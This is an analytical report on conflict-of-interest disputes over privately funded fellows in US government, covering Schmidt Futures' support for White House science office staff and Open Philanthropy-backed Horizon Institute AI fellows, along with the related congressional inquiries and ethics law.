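The Talent Hub had more than 20 funders, and Schmidt Futures provided less than 30 percent of the money. It could still have been the largest funder, since an equal split among 20 funders would be 5 percent each. The Tech Transparency Project found that the Federation's 2021 annual report listed Schmidt Futures first among its funders, and that a journal article credited Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to set up the Day One Project. The exact amount it gave is hard to check because Schmidt Futures was a company and, unlike a private foundation, did not have to publish its grants.

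Ho's email is the best evidence on whether the money was tied to particular people. It linked Schmidt Futures to Aidinoff by name, which is hard to reconcile with a pool whose donors have no connection to individual placements. But it also suggests that officials had already chosen Aidinoff and were looking for someone to pay him. That gives the funder less control than choosing the fellow would, although the officials may still feel indebted to it.

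### More than two dozen officials

Thompson's second report, on 22 December 2022, said Schmidt was helping to pay more than two dozen officials across the administration through the Federation. Two days earlier, the Tech Transparency Project had published a count of at least 24. It listed the Departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation, the Office of Management and Budget and the Federal Trade Commission among the agencies where Schmidt had "allies". Most of the Federation's fellows worked outside the science office, although the Washington Times (2022) described it as the place where they worked.

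These totals count people supported by a fund that Schmidt contributed to, so they do not show that he chose those people. Only a few had a documented tie to him. John Whitmer, a Federation fellow at the Education Department, appeared in a conference listing as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow" and also advised Schmidt Futures.

Jonathan Lipman, a fellow at the General Services Administration, was listed on Schmidt Futures' staff page during his fellowship. His name disappeared from the Federation's online list of fellows between 23 and 29 March 2022, around the time of Politico's first report. The Tech Transparency Project suggested that the Federation was hiding the connection. That is possible, but his name may have come off the list because his fellowship had ended.

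Schmidt's investments gave critics good reason to look closely. Grassley's letter listed his investments in Google, the AI companies Abacus.AI and Sandbox AQ, and Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military. Winters also cited his 20 percent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. Schmidt had also chaired a federal commission on AI, and the government withheld from the public all 38 pages of his financial disclosure for that role.

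The Tech Transparency Project tried to match the fellows' placements to Schmidt's investments. For example, at least six fellows went to the Energy Department, and Schmidt had invested in clean energy start-ups. Another worked on AI and immigration at an agency that appeared to have contracts with Rebellion Defense. But someone with an estimated $21 billion fortune and investments in so many industries will have a stake in the work of many agencies. The group did not identify any decision by a fellow that made Schmidt money.

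### The replies

A White House official denied that Lander had broken any ethics rules. The official told Pager that Congress had given agencies "multiple pathways" for bringing in staff from outside government, and that ethics counsel had approved these arrangements. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Wallace, the office's top lawyer, who had objected. Other lawyers may have approved the arrangements, or Wallace's team may have approved some and opposed others.

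Schmidt Futures responded on the day of the first Politico report with its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022). It said it was one of 20 contributors to a fund that a neutral party administered according to agencies' needs, and that it had no control over appointments, policies or the choice of agencies. It also pointed out that pooled philanthropic money had helped staff the government for more than 25 years. In E&E News' *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden's embattled science office*, OSTP's defenders likewise said that using outside fellows and consultants was customary.

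Schmidt Futures also said its staff had made no policy decisions through OSTP, and that Politico had given no example of one. This was a fair challenge to the claim of undue influence, but it does not resolve the legal question about Kalil, because consultants advise and section 208 covers advice as well as decisions.

Schmidt Futures based its legal defence partly on OSTP's founding statute, which requires the director to use the personnel of private organisations "to the fullest extent possible". The statute clearly supports bringing in outsiders, but the passage the company quoted does not mention conflicts of interest, so it is unlikely to exempt anyone from the criminal ethics laws.

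After the December report, Schmidt's spokesperson told Politico that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". The Federation says its firewall keeps funders out of placement decisions. Host agencies make the final choice among its candidates. Outsiders cannot fully verify the firewall, but nobody has published evidence that Schmidt Futures chose a Federation fellow.

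### Senator Grassley's six requests

Republicans in both chambers had already written to the White House in 2022 about alleged financial conflicts at OSTP, according to Research Professional News' *Politicians demand answers over alleged conflicts of interest*. Grassley's letter of 10 January 2023 was much more specific. He asked OSTP to provide the following by 24 January:

1. a list of everyone who had worked there on an IPA assignment under Biden, with their titles and duties
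2. a list of those whose salaries the Federation had funded in whole or in part
3. records about the IPA agreements for both groups, including their terms on pay, supervision and conflicts of interest
4. all records mentioning the Federation, the Day One Project, Schmidt, Schmidt Futures or its operating company
5. all communications with those organisations
6. a description of how OSTP recruits IPA assignees and handles their conflicts of interest

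Four of Grassley's six requests covered only IPA assignments. Kalil was an unpaid consultant, so he would not have been on either list and would have turned up only in the broad searches for records and emails. Grassley also did not specifically ask for recusals or section 208 waivers, which would have been the best evidence of how OSTP handled a conflict.

Grassley wrote to ten agencies in all, including the Energy Department, but he had little power to make them answer. Federal News Network described him as the top Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, but Democrats held the majority. For that reason, COSSA, an association of social science organisations, doubted in *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* that the inquiry would make much progress.

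No reply from OSTP appears to be public. Six months after the deadline, Blevins and Roan wrote that the office had still not disclosed how many IPA assignees and fellows it had under Biden, although it had typically given such figures on request under earlier presidents. They suggested that Congress ask which nonprofits were paying OSTP staff and how much each contributed.

In April 2022, Protect the Public's Trust filed a Freedom of Information Act request for OSTP's communications with Schmidt Futures, the Federation and other organisations. In June the office estimated that it would finish within four weeks, but it had produced nothing by 2 December, when the group sued.

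In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked agencies for information about people they had brought in through the IPA to carry out Biden's executive order on AI, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Governing by Assignment*, thought the scrutiny of IPA staff was warranted but muddled, because critics treated every assignment alike. An assignee who leads part of an agency raises more serious concerns than one who evaluates a programme part-time. They proposed that department heads approve certain assignments and that agencies publish more about senior assignees.

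### What broke a rule and what only looked bad

No investigator appears to have publicly found that the Schmidt money violated an ethics law. The only established violation was Lander's bullying of staff, which broke the White House's workplace policy and was unrelated to the funding.

Several arrangements looked bad but were probably lawful. The Federation could use pooled donations to pay fellows on valid IPA assignments. Schmidt's AI investments did not bar those fellows from AI policy work, because section 208 does not cover the interests of a sponsor's funder. Kalil could keep his salary from Schmidt Futures because the ban on outside pay, section 209, exempts people who serve without government pay.

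Fox News reported in 2023, citing emails that Protect the Public's Trust had obtained, that Lander and his family flew to a retreat in Montana in July 2021 on a plane chartered by Schmidt Futures. His spokesperson said the White House counsel's office had approved the trip and that he had reimbursed the expenses. If he paid full market value, the flight was not a gift under the Standards of Conduct. Taking it was still unwise for the head of an office whose lawyers were worried about Schmidt's influence.

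Aidinoff's legal status is less certain. Blevins and Roan describe the two Schmidt-funded staff as IPA assignees from the Federation, but the agreements are not public. If the Federation took Aidinoff on only for this placement, he could not have met the requirement of 90 days' prior employment, and the fellowship lasted only six weeks. An invalid assignment would not automatically make his pay illegal, since he might have qualified for the same exemption as Kalil if he received no government salary. After he became acting chief of staff, a job that usually involves staffing, he would normally have had to stay out of OSTP's dealings with the Federation for a year, including decisions about taking more of its fellows.

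Kalil's case raises the most serious legal question, even though his pay was probably lawful. He was still Schmidt Futures' employee, so section 208 treated the company's financial interests as his own. It is less clear whether Schmidt's personal investments counted too, since OGE has not given general guidance on the interests of an employer's parent or affiliates. Four months of full-time work would be about 87 days, short enough for Kalil to count as a special government employee, but section 208 applies to special government employees too. Whether he broke it depends on which matters he worked on, which OSTP has not published. The same question applies to Lipman if he was working for Schmidt Futures during his fellowship.

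## The 2023 dispute over fellows linked to AI safety funders

On 13 October 2023, about eighteen months after its first report on Eric Schmidt, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from the billionaire Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the movement's members believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

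Critics feared that the fellows would draw Washington's attention to distant catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing, such as spreading bias and misinformation. Some also suspected that this would suit AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

### Where the fellows worked

Most of the fellows Bordelon described in any detail were in Congress. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow, though Young's worked on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

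| Host | Fellows reported | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State | Current and former fellows, number not given | The executive branch statutes and the Standards of Conduct, for anyone with an appointment or on a detail |
| Four senators' offices, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee | At least six, one of whom the Commerce Committee had since hired | House or Senate rules |
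| RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and other think tanks | Number not given | The think tank's own policies |

Bordelon did not describe the agency fellows' duties. These fellows were probably few, since only three of the 15 in Horizon's first cohort went to executive agencies. Some may have already finished their fellowships, because he counted former fellows who still worked in government.

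The article stated that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) repeated this in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. As explained under step one, the IPA does not cover the offices of members of Congress or committees. The mistake made the congressional and agency fellows seem to raise the same legal problem, although section 208 could apply only to the agency fellows.

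### How Horizon began and chose its fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had a doctorate in political science and had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI before he helped launch CSET, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that while recruiting for CSET in 2019, he kept meeting technical experts who were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. He knew of few programmes that could train them. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship and to house it until he could set up a nonprofit.

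Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, told Bordelon that Horizon's founders had consulted for Open Philanthropy during that period. He said that even then, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing fellows. Both organisations said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Zwetsloot said that the fellows held a range of views on the subject and that Horizon did not steer them to particular congressional offices.

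Bordelon found a recruitment document that is harder to reconcile with this. The document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, stated that the programme would consider, among others, people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share a particular worldview. By the time of the article, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests.

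The document does not prove that anyone screened for beliefs, because a person can be interested in catastrophic risk without believing that catastrophe is likely. But an applicant who read it could reasonably have concluded that sharing the funder's concerns would help. It probably also affected who applied, which a selection panel can't correct afterwards. The document is good evidence that the funder's priorities were part of early recruitment, but much weaker evidence about the cohorts Horizon chose once it was independent.

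### The argument that the fellows had a conflict

The critics' case, pieced together from their comments in the article, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and to Anthropic, a rival AI company that a former OpenAI executive had founded.
2. It wanted rules aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI.
3. Such rules would help the companies already in the lead.
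4. Fellows on its money therefore had a conflict of interest when they worked on AI policy.

#### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Bordelon reported these ties:

| Date | Tie | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, a software company that Moskovitz founded and ran | OpenAI declined to comment and Asana did not respond |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million | Levine said this was a grant for safety work and bought no shares |
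| 2021 | Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic | Moskovitz said he invested to promote safety and would put any returns into philanthropy |
| As of October 2023 | Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI | None beyond OpenAI's and Asana's above |
| As of October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was one of Anthropic's four board members | Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic |
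| As of October 2023 | Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Anthropic declined to comment on the record |

VentureBeat also reported that Karnofsky had been on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit until 2021. Horizon's link to OpenAI was more direct than most of these, because Helen Toner was on both organisations' boards in 2022.

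Nobody disputed these facts, but some matter more than others. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic could rise in value, as could any shares Daniela Amodei held as a co-founder, while the OpenAI grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares. Moskovitz had promised to give away his returns, so he did not expect to get richer from the investment himself, but his philanthropy would have had more to spend if Anthropic did well.

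#### Whether the rules would help the companies

Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risk was publicly known. It had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and in 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. It also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which later organised a public letter warning that AI might cause human extinction. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy also funded people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

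The main disagreement was about licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would put costs specifically on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, giving start-ups with less dangerous systems an advantage. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

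Raji and Levine could both be right, because they had different competitors in mind. A licence that applies only above a high threshold exempts small companies while they stay small. If one of those companies wants to build a model as powerful as OpenAI's, it needs a licence too, and OpenAI will have had years of practice. Which effect is larger depends on the threshold and the cost of complying, and neither side offered an estimate.

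This argument would not need to be settled for an official subject to section 208, because the law covers losses as well as gains. An official who owned Anthropic shares would have to stay out of a licensing rule that directly and predictably affected the company, even if the rule were sure to cost the company money.

#### From the funder to the fellow

Even if Open Philanthropy stood to gain from licensing, a fellow has a conflict of interest only if they have some reason to care about that gain. The critics did not show that Open Philanthropy gave any fellow instructions, or that any fellow's pay or renewal depended on the policies they worked on. Zwetsloot said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Levine called it misguided to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

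Among the congressional hosts, Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's fellow always worked under senior staff, and the House Science Committee said much the same. Those replies address formal authority, but a senator can make every decision and still depend on the one person in the office who understands the subject. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond.

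In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, an interview with Schreckinger (2023), Bordelon said that even critics thought most of the people involved sincerely feared an AI catastrophe. He was more worried that so much money was going to one set of questions. He said that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the topic, but that think tanks found its money hard to refuse and sceptics in Washington had become reluctant to criticise it on the record.

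That complaint is stronger than the financial one because it does not assume a hidden motive and is consistent with the size of the grants. It concerns a funder's policy aims, which conflict-of-interest law does not cover.

### What the critics wanted

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also thought they should not draft legislation or brief lawmakers on topics where their backers might gain. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description fits Blumenthal's fellow better than the others, since most Horizon fellows were not on leave from AI companies.

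Stretton's rule would go well beyond section 208 if it were applied to agencies. Open Philanthropy had policy interests in both AI and biosecurity, the two subjects on which most Horizon fellows worked. The rule would therefore have barred them from nearly all the work their hosts wanted them to do, unless Horizon had replaced its main funder. A narrower version would be easier to administer. For example, while Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, an agency could have kept Horizon fellows from working on any regulation that singled out the few companies building the most advanced models. Supervisors already have the power to assign work that way.

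David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and longtime chair of the board that oversaw the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure" of where fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group setting up a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

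The suspicion of masking seems overstated. Open Philanthropy had published the first cohort's names and hosts beside the size of its grant, and Horizon listed its fellows online, where Bordelon found many of them. A nonprofit employer also has an ordinary purpose, because the IPA requires a sponsor to employ the people it lends. But Skaggs's request was reasonable even if his guess about the motive was wrong. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total for spending after the first grant.

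### Applying the rules to the agency fellows

Bordelon did not allege that anyone had broken the law. Stretton described what fellows "should not be allowed" to do, which implies that the rules allowed it, and Lazzaro said the IPA permitted the arrangement. None of the later reports or congressional letters described below identified a statute that a fellow had violated.

Whether Horizon could pay the fellows at Defense, Homeland Security and State depends on how each was placed there. If a fellow was on a valid IPA detail, Horizon could pay the salary, even though the money had come from Open Philanthropy. Whether the detail was valid is less certain because of the 90-day rule. If an agency had instead hired the fellow on a federal salary, any continuing pay from Horizon would have raised the same section 209 problem that Fellow A would face without an IPA agreement.

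Section 208 would have imputed Horizon's financial interests to a fellow on detail, but not Open Philanthropy's or Moskovitz's. No one reported that Horizon owned shares in an AI company. The fellow could therefore have worked on a general AI rule, and probably even on a contract with Anthropic, unless some other tie disqualified them.

The most likely such tie would be the fellow's own work history. If Blumenthal's fellow had gone to the Department of Homeland Security instead, an ethics official would have asked whether the fellow still had a stake in OpenAI. If so, section 208 would have barred the fellow from working on matters that directly affected the company. Even without a stake, the fellow would normally have had to avoid OpenAI's contracts and other matters in which it was a party for a year. Those rules do not apply to Senate aides, so they did not cover one of the clearest personal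 ties in the article.

A widely read article about Horizon's fellows reported Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic in October 2023, which may also have changed what fellows needed to do. A fellow who later worked on a rule affecting Anthropic could not easily claim not to know about the investment, and would have had good reason to use the impartiality rule's catch-all clause.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

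In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped write the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. Among other things, the order required developers of powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior scientist there, Jeff Alstott, had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House until 2022. Bordelon also obtained a recording of a meeting at which other RAND employees worried that the think tank was becoming a vehicle for effective altruism.

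The most detailed summary of the evidence is Senator Ted Cruz's letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contained the reporting rules. He added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), Matheny told an internal meeting days before the signing that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an upcoming executive action.

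RAND played down its part in Biden's executive order. A spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) includes another reply, in which RAND described its contribution as the normal think tank work of doing research and sharing it. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That can be true even if his staff sent drafts, and it does not contradict his remark about RAND's analyses. RAND also said that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect its recommendations.

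The drafts are strong evidence that an organisation with Open Philanthropy funding affected federal AI policy, but not evidence about fellows in agencies. RAND hosted Horizon fellows, and Matheny sat on a Horizon board, but none of these accounts identified a Horizon fellow among the drafters.

The legal position also differed, because a think tank employee can send the White House a draft without becoming a federal official and so is not covered by section 208. Matheny left the White House in June 2022. If the one-year limit on contacts by former senior staff applied to him, it expired about four months before the president signed the order.

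### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz began by writing to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department in July 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced the inquiry. He reasoned that someone else may have done the agencies' work, because they had finished every task due within 180 days of the AI order while hiring only 150 people for AI roles.

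In his letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz cited Bordelon's October article for the concern that fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He also cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Commerce. Cruz asked for the name, title, office and duties of everyone at Commerce on an IPA assignment, and for each written agreement.

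Cruz's request improved on Senator Grassley's from the year before by also covering special government employees and similar programmes, so the list might have included someone in the position of Schmidt Futures' Tom Kalil. But Cruz did not ask for any recusals or waivers, or who funded the sponsors, so a complete answer could have named Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

Cruz's letters also did not clearly distinguish companies from philanthropists. He wrote that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside", although companies can't lend staff under the IPA. He named two officials with company ties, former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but did not identify either as an outside-funded fellow. In the RAND letter he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. The reported money had gone the other way, from Open Philanthropy to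 OpenAI and from Moskovitz to Anthropic.

Axios predicted that the inquiry could become a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate. They did, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, but he does not appear to have published any findings about the fellows.

### The later reports on export controls

The Washington Examiner article of 6 November 2025 came closest to describing a real Fellow A. It reported that a data scientist had spent a Horizon fellowship at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's chip export rules. According to Horizon's profile, the fellow researched export controls and how far they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Another fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both received offers to stay in government.

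The Examiner noted that many effective altruists favour strict controls on chip sales to China. The fellow at the bureau was therefore working on a question that mattered to Horizon's original funder. That did not make the work unlawful, since background research may not be a particular matter until it feeds into a specific rule, and Horizon had no evident financial stake in the outcome. Horizon told the newspaper that hosts alone decided what fellows did, and that its fellows and donors came from across the political spectrum. An unnamed source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism or export controls.

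A second report, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), had better documents and a more influential subject. Matheny had run CSET before he joined the White House in 2021. Records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed that he used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on chip exports to China. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic around the time Buchanan started. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

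The same records weaken the claim that a donor paid for the policy. Georgetown University paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed the university for both every month. Under section 208, Georgetown's interests counted as Buchanan's own, but Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic did not. A chip export rule would have had little direct effect on a university. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied" with the ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

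Matheny had recently left Georgetown, so he had a covered relationship with it, and IPA agreements include the university as a party. Under the impartiality rule, he may have needed permission to arrange the assignment. The article did not pursue this question, and it is not public whether he had permission.

Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer removes any doubt about personal profit, but the charity now gains when Anthropic does well. Neither Moskovitz's interest nor the charity's is imputed to a fellow paid by Horizon, unless the fellow starts negotiating for a job at the charity.

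### The attack on effective altruism since 2025

By late 2025 Open Philanthropy's network had a critic in the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it and named Moskovitz as one of its backers. Sacks objected that the network wanted too much regulation, whereas the critics in 2023 had mostly feared it would distract government from regulating present harms.

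In September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) describes the campaign as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they led to legislation.

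Horizon's list of past hosts for its 2027 cohort includes the same department. Officials who wanted to stop taking Horizon's fellows could decline to sign the agreements without showing that anyone had a conflict. A fellow already serving would be more vulnerable if an agency treated effective altruism as a conflict in itself, but the impartiality rule's note on political and moral views does not support doing so.

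### Whether the fellows changed policy

Horizon fellows worked in offices that made AI policy, and some took part in making it. Photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and according to an Open Philanthropy web page, fellows would help draft legislation. But no report has identified a provision of a law or rule that would have been different without a particular fellow.

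The Examiner's best congressional example is Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow wrote all of it, Banks might have introduced a similar bill anyway, because many Republicans who worry about China's military support such controls for reasons unconnected to effective altruism.

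The public record is even thinner for agencies. The profile of the fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a research topic but no resulting rule. In one of the clearest achievements that Zwetsloot described to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services helped run its programme of free home COVID tests and masks, which had nothing to do with AI. He also gave examples that are hard to connect to catastrophic AI risk, such as checking AI tools for fairness and studying technology infrastructure in Africa.

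The cases of Buchanan and the RAND drafters are better evidence that people from organisations Open Philanthropy funded could affect policy, but both involved senior specialists with White House contacts, which a first-time fellow would usually lack. It is also unclear how much the funding mattered, since donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Examiner acknowledged. The six recommendations that appeared in the executive order may have come from Alstott, or they may have been common ground among the officials and experts he was already working with. Drafts with dates and authors would help show which explanation is right.

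A researcher could also compare offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that did not. The Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices where Horizon had placed fellows. But an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably already planning to work on AI, so a simple comparison would make fellows look more influential than they are. It would be fairer to compare host offices with offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one. Horizon probably knows which offices those are, because it makes the introductions.
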